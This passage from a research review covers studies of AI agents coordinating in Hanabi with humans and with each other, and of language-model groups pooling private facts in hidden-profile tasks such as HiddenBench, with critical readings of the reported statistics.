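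*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 241 people played with a selection of eight agents. The team's score again only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made obviously good moves or obviously bad ones, such as discarding a card it knew to be playable. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should reward high scores but also discourage moves that look irrational to a person.

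Researchers are also developing standard questionnaires for such opinions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### piKL3: learning from human games

An agent can learn human conventions by imitating records of human play, a method called behavioural cloning. But the clone also learns people's mistakes, and it may play badly in situations that are rare in the records. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried to make a clone stronger without losing its human style. They started with about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, with an average score of about 16.

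Their method, piKL3, gives each possible action a a weight,

weight(a) = p(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where p(a) is the probability that the clone would take the action and Q(a) is the expected score from a search of possible continuations. The coefficient λ sets how closely the agent follows human habits. Suppose the clone gives one hint 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, but the second is worth one point more. With λ = 10, their weights are 0.60 and 0.33 (leaving out a factor common to both), so the agent prefers the usual hint. With λ = 1, the second hint's weight rises to 0.82, and the agent prefers that one.

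Hu and colleagues used this rule in three steps:

1. They generated 250,000 games with different values of λ and trained a network on them to imitate players of different strengths.
2. They trained an agent to play well with these simulated people, with a penalty for actions that the original clone considered unlikely.
3. They added a search during play to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

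They then recruited 56 testers through social media, games forums and Hanabi communities. Each tester played with a human expert, with piKL3 and with a simpler agent trained to partner the original clone. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Partners had random usernames and could not chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

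| Testers' own skill rating | Number | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All testers | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts. Its overall lead was 2.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 if we treat the games as independent, so chance could explain it. The result also depends on the mix of testers, 25 per cent of whom were experts. Experts did best with other experts, while beginners and intermediate players did better with either agent than with experts. On these averages, the human experts would have had the higher overall average if more than about 56 per cent of the testers had been experts.

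Hu and colleagues suggest that experts can predict one another because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. Those conventions are of little use with a beginner who hasn't learned them. The agents had also learned from Board Game Arena, where the strongest players are less common.

In a second trial, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. With piKL3, they averaged 22.23 points and reached 25 in 32 per cent of games. With the simpler agent, they averaged 21.21 and reached 25 in 23 per cent. Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for the share of games reaching 25). The trial was too small to test which of piKL3's three steps mattered.

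### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Trials with people are expensive, slow and hard to repeat. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built stand-ins for human players, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. All the games followed H-Group conventions.

They first trained clones on these games. The clones often lost all their lives when playing with copies of themselves, in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved them through self-play, while penalising departures from the clone's behaviour. The training minimised

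(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new agent's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. It is zero when they are identical. (Here too, a larger λ means closer adherence to human play.) With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the four finished stand-ins lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4 per cent of games.

In a separate experiment, the penalty kept the agent closer to human play during self-play. A two-player clone correctly predicted 67 per cent of the moves in human games it had not seen. After self-play without the penalty, the agent predicted only 33 per cent and played badly with the clone. With the penalty at λ = 0.13, it predicted 61 per cent and achieved the highest self-play score, 23.42.

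The stand-ins are not public, so developers can't train against them. A developer registers in advance and gets one evaluation of 1,000 games. For training, Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They kept the dataset small to encourage methods that need little human data.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
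|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Partner trained with a clone | Public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | Public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions | None specifically | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | None specifically | 5.43 | 14.38 |
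| Clone | Public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Partner trained with a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

(The figures are average scores with the stand-ins.)

In two-player games, off-belief learning, which starts from the literal meaning of hints, beat every method that used the public games. The last row suggests that those methods had too little data, since a partner trained with a clone did much better when the clone had learned from the whole collection.

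DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose each move from a written description of the game. Giving it a text explaining the basic H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but the model still scored zero in at least half of those games. Its results are less certain than the others because it played only 100 games. The published prompt also swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives. This mistake may have lowered the scores, although later lines in the prompt state the correct limits.

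### How far can a stand-in replace a person?

The stand-ins play much like the people they learned from. In two-player games, the move the human made was the one they rated most likely 63 per cent of the time, and it was among their top four 95 per cent of the time. An exact match is too strict a test because several moves may be reasonable. The stand-ins also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information on the cards they played. When Dizdarević and colleagues checked one game in detail, they judged that the stand-ins followed H-Group conventions in 88 per cent of moves. Many of the errors came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

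But these comparisons cover only one community. The two-player games from hanab.live averaged 23.09 points, about seven more than those from Board Game Arena. The lowest hanab.live score was 1, so the collection seems to leave out lost games, which would count as zero. A high score with the stand-ins is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with beginners, although beginners and intermediate players gained most from an artificial partner in the piKL3 trial.

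Even skilled players may come to play differently from the stand-ins. The H-Group sometimes changes its conventions, according to its *Intro & Warning*, but the stand-ins still play by the old ones. Experienced players also can't follow conventions too rigidly in harder variants of the game (Chen, 2023, *the depth of hanabi*).

A stand-in can respond to surprising moves within a game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next, get bored, or lose trust in its partner. It could not have revealed that people disliked the Other-Play agent, because that agent scored no worse than SmartBot. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins with real players, and they call such a test the "ultimate validation".

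### Giving agents the conventions in plain language

People who join the H-Group learn its conventions by reading about them. Chirra and colleagues tried the same with their coding agents, the language models that write complete game-playing programs. They gave the models a text with worked examples that described the most basic conventions, called Level 1.

In tests, the programs played with stand-ins from the 2025 challenge and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a rule-based program written by a member of the Hanabi community and set to follow Level 1. When playing with copies of themselves, the stand-ins averaged 23.80 points and the bot averaged 21.05.

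| Agent, two-player Hanabi | Cross-play within the method | With the stand-ins | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with strong entropy reward | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
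| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Among the trained baselines, the agents with the best cross-play score did worst with the stand-ins, and they also did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. They had learned to coordinate with one another, but nothing in their training favoured the conventions that people use. (Dizdarević and colleagues reported 21.04 for off-belief learning with the stand-ins, not 19.70, so scores from the two studies are not exactly comparable.)

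The text greatly improved the programs' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot but made little consistent difference with the stand-ins, possibly because the stand-ins learned from players who also used more advanced conventions. The models probably knew something about the conventions already, since the four that Chirra and colleagues quizzed earned 83 to 89 per cent of the marks for describing them. Applying the conventions was harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned 83 per cent for its descriptions, solved only 42 per cent of the worked examples.

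Weaker models could not turn the text into a good program. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 points in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them.

Even the best programs scored about three points less in cross-play than the strongest trained agents. Chirra and colleagues suspected that it is hard to write code that draws the right inferences from a long game, which a neural network can learn to do through practice. Their hybrid method therefore trains a network by self-play and adds a penalty of

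−0.2 · log p(a),

where a is the action that the written program would take in the same position and p(a) is the probability that the network gives it. The penalty is small when the network agrees with the program and grows as the network makes that action less likely. The program thus steers the network towards human conventions, while self-play teaches it to use them well.

The hybrids came close to the best trained agents in cross-play and had the highest scores with both human-style partners. They also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot did with a copy of itself. In five-player games, however, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.03 points with the bot, while the written programs averaged 20.91.

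The conventions also let agents use the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card that nobody has pointed out. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs never completed a finesse without the text, but completed 32 per cent of the available simple finesses with it. The hybrid completed 45 per cent, close to the Will-Hanabi bot's 48 per cent. These opportunities arose on only about one turn in 250, so finesses can explain little of the difference in score.

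No people took part in this study, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating its results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. Both test partners follow H-Group conventions, so we also can't tell how the hybrids would play with someone unfamiliar with those conventions.

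## How well do language models play Hanabi when they choose each move themselves?

A language model can play Hanabi directly, by reading a description of the position and choosing a move on each turn, rather than writing a program to play for it as coding agents do. In published tests of direct play, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Those models date from 2025, so today's best may do better.

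*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each team consisted of two to five copies of one model, and the copies could communicate only through the game. Every model played the same ten deals for each team size, so a lucky shuffle could not favour one model over another, though ten games is a small sample.

A team that lost its third life kept the points it had earned. Hayler and colleagues point out that studies of trained agents usually score such a game as zero, which makes the language models look better by comparison.

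### Who keeps track of what each player knows?

A hint gives information about every card in a hand. If Bob holds a yellow 5 and a red 1 and Alice points out his red card, he also learns that the other card is not red. Ramesh and colleagues compared three set-ups that differ in who keeps track of such facts.

| Set-up | What the model receives | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The colours and ranks that hints have named, for its own and its teammates' cards | What the hints rule out |
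| Sherlock | The same, plus every colour and rank that the hints leave possible for each card, advice on strategy, and instructions to calculate probabilities | What the discards and visible cards rule out |
| Mycroft | The colours and ranks that hints have named for its own cards, plus its notes from its previous turn | What the hints rule out, and what each teammate knows |

(In all three, the model can see its teammates' cards.)

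### How do the scores compare with those of people and trained agents?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points with the Watson prompt. The other models averaged fewer than 10. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, and o3 did best with two players. Both models date from the first half of 2025. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues still cited this study's best two-player average, 17.5, as the highest reached by earlier methods based on language models.

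Ramesh and colleagues compare these results with scores from other sources:

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language models without extended reasoning, 2024–25 | Below 10 |
| Best reasoning models, 2025 | About 15 to 18 |
| R3D2, a trained agent from 2025 that reads the game as text | At least 20 with two to four players, about 18 with five |
| Search agents of Lerer and colleagues, 2020 | Above 23 |
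| Experienced people | About 18 to 23 |

They also collected 80,699 results that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models scored at about the 25th percentile of these games. People choose which games to log, so the logged results may not be typical.

Experienced players may owe part of their lead to inferring more from hints than their literal meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated each played card's chance of failing from only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. For example, if eight unseen cards fit the hints and three are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. In 425 two-player games from hanab.live, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The cards they played failed 5.3 per cent of the time, while the cards with the lowest calculated risk on the same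 turns would have failed 15.6 per cent.

So a partner's choices conveyed more than the literal content of the hints, although the calculation doesn't measure how much more. The study did not include language models, so we can't tell how much of people's lead over them this explains.

### When do supplied deductions help?

Switching from Watson to Sherlock helped most reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, but o4-mini gained only 0.6 on average and did slightly worse in larger teams.

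Sherlock lowered the score of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 4.1 points and Grok-3's by 3.9. These models could follow simple instructions such as "always play the safe move", but requests to calculate probabilities often confused them, and many lost all their lives sooner. Some mistakes were more basic, such as when one model played a green 5 on a green stack that had reached only 2, on the grounds that this would earn three points.

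Sherlock adds deductions, advice and instructions at once, so these results don't show which mattered. To find out, Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 points with Watson and 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark, *SPIN-Bench* (2025). The *SPIN-Bench* prompt also lists the possible colours and ranks of each card, and removing those lists raised the average to 15.4. Sherlock, which includes the lists and tells the model to calculate probabilities from them, reached 16.1. The differences are small for ten games on a single deal, but they suggest the lists help little unless the prompt tells the model to use them.

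### What happens when a model keeps its own record?

Ramesh and colleagues retested four of the best models with Mycroft, which required each model to record what every player knew. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower than they had with Sherlock, while Grok-3-mini scored 2.1 points lower and o3 scored 1.2 points lower.

Such a record is easy to get wrong because cards change position. When Bob plays his second card, the cards after it move up, and a model that doesn't update its notes will attach old hints to the wrong cards. Those notes are part of its input on the next turn, so one mistake can lead to others.

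To measure the errors, the researchers had o4-mini compare models' notes from five-player games with the game program's record. It gave Grok-3-mini's notes an overall rating of 0.46 and its own 0.25, so a preference for its own work can't explain the difference. Models also waste hints when they forget what teammates know. In early trials that didn't provide this information, models often repeated hints that their teammates had already received.

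Asking models to guess their teammates' intentions did not reliably help. In one experiment, several copies of a model analysed each position and another copy chose the move. One of the analysing copies guessed what teammates had meant by their earlier moves. One two-player team with this setup scored 23, but a few others scored below 10, and the researchers removed that copy from two-player games.

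### Do mixed teams of language models work?

Ramesh and colleagues also replaced one o4-mini player in each team with Grok-3-mini. Under Mycroft, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points across the four team sizes, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, a single Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

By contrast, agents trained only in self-play often scored almost nothing with partners they had not trained with, because they had learned different conventions for giving and reading hints. The language models had not trained together and probably relied more on the literal meaning of hints, which is the same for every player.

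The scoring rule also makes the contrast look larger, since only the language models kept their points from lost games. The study tested only one pair of models, so other pairs may be less compatible.

An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 benchmark by Agashe and colleagues in which most language models scored very few points in Hanabi, but did no worse with unfamiliar partners. Most of their scores were too low to fall much further, though the benchmark's best two-player set-up averaged 13.33 points, according to Chirra and colleagues.

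### Do better players understand their partners better?

A team's score doesn't show whether its members understood one another's hints. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure this separately in five-player games with 14 models. Each time a player gave a hint, the program collected three statements:

1. The hinter explained why it had chosen the hint.
2. The player who received the hint said what it thought the hinter meant.
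3. The hinter predicted how the other player would interpret the hint.

After the game, another language model judged how well the statements matched. Agreement between the first two statements gave a score for first-order theory of mind, or working out what a partner intends. Agreement between the last two gave a score for second-order theory of mind, which here means predicting how a partner will interpret one's own intentions.

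Every model scored higher at interpreting hints (the first-order score) than at predicting how a partner would interpret them (the second-order score). DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 on the first and 68 on the second. Across the 14 models, points in the game correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret a hint.

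The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With only 14 models, a difference between 0.76 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance. Stronger models may also do better on all three measures because of their general ability. A high theory-of-mind score also did not guarantee good play. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Qwen3-30B on both kinds of theory of mind, but earned only 1.8 points out of 25 per game, while Qwen3-30B earned 4.9.

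The statements may also be misleading. A model's stated reason for a hint may not be why it chose that hint, and two copies of a model may agree on a poor interpretation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the judge's reasoning ability.

### One model, several scores

Published results for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, show how much a score depends on the test.

| Study | Conditions | Average out of 25 |
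|---|---|---|
| *SPIN-Bench* | Two players | 6 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Two players | 14.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Five players | 7.5 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Two players, with a stand-in for a human, rules only | 5.4 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | The same, with human conventions explained | 9.9 |

(Liang and colleagues use a 100-point scale, so their score of 30 becomes 7.5 here.)

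The difference between the first two scores is the most surprising, because the model, team size and scoring rule were the same. The prompts differed, but when Ramesh and colleagues tried both with Grok-3-mini, the *SPIN-Bench* prompt did better than the Watson prompt, so a worse prompt is not an obvious explanation. *SPIN-Bench* did not report the number of games or which deals it used, so a few bad games may have produced its low average.

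Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they advise researchers to repeat the request until they get a valid move. A test that handles such answers differently could give the same model a very different score.

The games in *LLM-HANABI* may simply have been shorter. DeepSeek-R1's games lasted 26 "rounds" on average. A round is presumably one turn, because the deck would run out before five players could each take 26 turns. Most models in the study by Ramesh and colleagues averaged more than 60 turns per game. A team that stops after 26 turns has little time to build its stacks, however well its members understand one another.

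The scores from Dizdarević and colleagues are lower partly because they count lost games as zero and partly because the model had to play with an unfamiliar partner that followed human conventions.

### Training a small model on Hanabi

Earlier attempts to train language models on Hanabi had mixed results. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA-7B played poorly after training on a small set of games. BERT and DistilBERT, much smaller models from 2018 and 2019, averaged about 10 points, and GPT-2 averaged about 4.5.

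Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, in two separate ways. In the first, it learned to imitate moves and explanations from o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its score by about 21 per cent, or one point.

In the second, it trained with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 positions in which o3 had rated every legal move from −1 to 1. The model answered 16 times for each position, and training made the answers with higher-rated moves more likely. With the Sherlock prompt, its average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 points, a gain of 156 per cent. That was 4.2 points above GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model, and about three points below o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, its average rose from 1.7 to 8.3.

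The trained model played five new deals for each team size, so it could not have memorised them. The other models played different deals, so small differences between their results and the trained model's are unreliable.

In one opening position, the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both immediately playable. Before imitation training, Qwen3-4B pointed out the partner's two 3s instead. Its reasoning treated a hint about 1s as redundant, on the mistaken basis that the partner already knew about them, which confused what the model could see with what its partner could see. After training, it pointed out the 1s, and the partner played one on the next turn, but the model's explanation still wrongly described the hint as identifying exactly one card.

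Reinforcement training also improved results on some other tasks. In a guessing game, ten agents each propose a number and try to make the total match a hidden target. They learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Their success rate rose from about 61 to 72 per cent over two sets of 200 games. Accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2 to 43.6 per cent. Scores on competition mathematics barely changed.

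The model may have learned a general skill of cooperation, or it may have gained practice at following instructions and keeping track of a changing situation, which could have helped with both the guessing game and the long texts. Training a similar model on a single-player game would help to separate these explanations.

### Evidence from newer models

Hayler and colleagues tested newer language models in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Smaller models did worse than larger ones, and most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often, the player who received a hint assumed that every card the hint identified should be played, but the hinter had not followed that rule. The general coordination advice that had helped models in the animal game did not improve their Hanabi scores.

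Hayler and colleagues tested models from 2026 on the animal game, in which Alice can signal with a light or give up points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the barrier is the safe choice with a stranger. They varied how much three of the models reasoned before choosing Alice's move. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the barrier to removing it 74 per cent of the time. Grok 4.5 rose from 26 to 49 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6 to 11 per cent. More reasoning lowered the average score of the older GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model more often relied on a convention that it and its partner had never agreed on.

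## Do groups of language models pool what each member alone knows?

In a hidden profile task, unlike in Hanabi, members may freely tell one another what they know. Each has to mention only a few facts that the others lack, but groups of people often fail to do this, and so do groups of language models. The task is hard because the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and only the pooled facts reveal the right one.

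### The student election experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had the most good attributes.

In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In others, Stasser and Titus divided A's good points and B's bad points among the members, so that each member's description made B look best.

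| Candidate | Full description | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 bad | 2 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good points, 4 bad | 1 good point, 1 bad |

(The remaining points were neutral.)

Every member had a different two of A's good points, so the group had all eight between them. In a third version, the descriptions favoured B for two members and C for the other two.

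Of the 18 groups that read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions. When the descriptions all favoured B, 61 per cent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards, while support for A fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Seven groups with divided information chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. There is little sign that any group discovered A's merits by pooling facts.

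Many later experiments found the same effect. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile task than when every member had all the information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*.

### Why do people dwell on what everyone already knows?

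Groups discuss private facts less often partly because fewer members can mention them. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. A group of n members then hears a shared fact, which all of them know, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but a private fact, which only one of them knows, with probability p. If p is 0.3, a group of four hears on average 76 per cent of the shared facts and 30 per cent of the private ones, even though no member favours shared facts.

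Stasser and Titus add that people tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile task is usually a wrong one. They asked members to list what they remembered before and after the discussion. Afterwards, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winning option's good points, most of which they had already read before the discussion. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which their teammates could have told them. Groups also repeat shared arguments more often, which may strengthen the effect, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to allow for the repetition.

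Even a complete exchange of facts may not lead to the right decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a written discussion that contained every fact. People still hardly ever found the right candidate. There was no live group, so poor discussion can't have been the only obstacle. Conflicting goals don't explain such failures either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

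### Where should the villagers go?

HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, adapts this design for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village threatened by heavy rain and must choose one of three shelters. All four know the same seven facts, and each also has one private fact.

| Place | What all four know | Private facts | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|---|
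| West City | The route crosses a bridge. Hotels are ready with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water. | The river will flood the bridge |
| East Town | The route goes through a tunnel. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck. | The fire blocks the tunnel route |
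| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. A mudslide blocks the trails. The school is usable but lacks privacy. | None | The driveway is still open |

North Hill looks like the worst choice from the shared facts alone. No single private fact rules out another place, because a high river matters only if more water is coming, and a fire matters only if it is on the route. If agents 1 and 2 combine their facts, they can eliminate West City, but East Town still looks better than North Hill. The group needs all four private facts to see that North Hill is the only place it can reach.

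Li and colleagues also gave this task to people. Each person earned a dollar for a right answer and another dollar if the whole group was right, so nobody could gain by withholding a fact.

### How Li and colleagues made the other tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three of HiddenBench's 65 tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people. They selected the other 57 from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1. They had instructed the model to include shared facts that pointed to a wrong answer and to give each member one private fact that was needed to solve the task.

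Li and colleagues filtered these candidate tasks by having copies of GPT-4.1 vote on each one without discussion, ten times with all the facts and ten times with each copy seeing only its own. They kept a task if at least 80 per cent of the votes were right when the copies had all the facts and at most 20 per cent were right when they did not.

An agent guessing among three options would be right 33 per cent of the time, so a score below 20 per cent means that the facts it has are misleading. The filter did not check whether the group needs every private fact, so some tasks may be solvable with only some of them. It also relied on a single model, and its thresholds may not hold for others. With all the facts, the 15 models in the main test scored from 43.5 to 98.1 per cent.

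### How did 15 models do?

The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, and each group consisted of copies of one model. After discussion, their votes were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 21.7 per cent before discussion, 67.1 per cent after it and 98.1 per cent with all the facts. The share of the gap between silence and full information that it recovered was therefore

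(67.1 − 21.7) / (98.1 − 21.7) = 59 per cent.

This share is a little high, because a silent group could have scored higher by ignoring its facts and guessing. If we take 33.3 per cent as the silent score, the share falls to 52 per cent.

A model that reasons well alone does not necessarily pool facts well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than it did alone with all the facts. Discussion made almost no difference for GPT-5 Nano.

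People were better than GPT-4.1 at pooling facts, but not at using those facts once they had them. On the three tasks Li and colleagues wrote themselves, 24 groups of four people talked by text for 15 minutes.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

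### Which changes to the discussion helped?

Li and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure by changing one part of the set-up at a time, mostly with GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

GPT-4.1 scored 10.8 per cent after five rounds of discussion, 23.3 per cent after 15 and 13.3 per cent after 20. The drop after 15 rounds is small enough to be chance, so we can't conclude that long discussions do harm. But a shortage of time is not the main problem, since even the best of these scores was 50 percentage points below the score with all the facts.

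Larger groups scored lower, falling from 51.4 per cent for groups of three to 32.1 per cent for groups of four and 2.3 per cent for groups of seven, so adding members clearly does not solve the problem. However, each group size had its own tasks, with only five for each size above four, and larger groups had more private facts to collect. If each member held one private fact and independently mentioned it with probability 0.8, all the facts would come up 51 per cent of the time in a group of three but only 21 per cent of the time in a group of seven. We should therefore expect some decline even if agents are just as forthcoming in large groups as in small ones. Larger human groups also tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, without necessarily making better decisions.

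Asking GPT-4.1 to be cooperative or to reason step by step made almost no difference, so an unhelpful tone did not explain the poor results. Telling the agents to share all their information raised the score to 46.7 per cent. They may have found this instruction hard to follow because the standard prompt also told them to keep each message to one or two sentences, and each agent in the evacuation task had eight facts.

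Some models agreed too soon, as when one agent endorsed East Town before the group had discussed the private facts. Li and colleagues therefore told some members to take an adversarial stance. One such member in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. Premature agreement can't be the whole problem, since adding dissent greatly lowered the score of a model that was already succeeding.

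Evidence from people is also mixed. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that three-person groups made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in groups split between B and C. In both experiments, members genuinely disagreed because of what they had read, whereas an agent told to disagree may argue just as hard against a right answer as against a wrong one.

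**Forced disclosure.** Li and colleagues next added everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 now scored 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2 per cent. The models could evidently combine the facts once they had them, so the failure lay in getting the facts into the discussion. A "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round helped GPT-4.1 much less, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned. (Silo-Bench, which splits up computations instead of evidence, points to a different weakness, in combining information that agents have already exchanged.)

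This result seems to set language models apart from the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's study, who hardly ever found the right answer even after reading every fact. The difference may come from the tasks, though. In HiddenBench, the private facts eliminate the wrong options, while people choosing a job candidate have to weigh strengths against weaknesses. A first impression may be easier to give up when a fact rules it out, such as a bridge being about to flood, than when another applicant has a few more good points.

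**A two-stage protocol.** Finally, Li and colleagues tried a fixed script that did not force agents to disclose everything:

1. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. Every agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

| Model, 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion | With a secretary | Two-stage protocol | Forced disclosure |
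|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 24.1% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | – | 74.3% | – |

So agents can pool most of what they need without being forced to reveal everything. But the table probably overstates the gain, because its scores for ordinary discussion are strangely low compared with the same models' scores on more of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1 per cent on the 58 tasks for four agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite scored 55.0 and 39.4 per cent on all 65 tasks. Either these 18 tasks were unusually hard or the baseline used different settings. Against the higher scores, the protocol's gains would be about 48, 18 and 35 points respectively, which is still a large improvement for a short script.

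The script also suits these tasks especially well because the leading option in a hidden profile task is nearly always wrong, and the private facts show why. Asking for reasons against that option is therefore close to asking for the private facts. A fair test of the protocol would include tasks in which the shared facts point to the right option, since the same request might then lead a group to abandon a good decision.

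### What if the agents know that their facts differ?

The agents in HiddenBench did not know that their information differed. If an agent assumes that everyone has read the same facts, it has no reason to repeat them, and may sensibly use its one or two sentences to make a recommendation. The low scores could therefore come from this reasonable but false assumption rather than from an inability to share information.

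To test this, Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 about the difference. Its score rose from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, about a quarter of the way to the 73.3 per cent it achieved with all the facts. So the false assumption explains some of the failure, but apparently not most of it. The estimate is rough because it comes from one model and three tasks.

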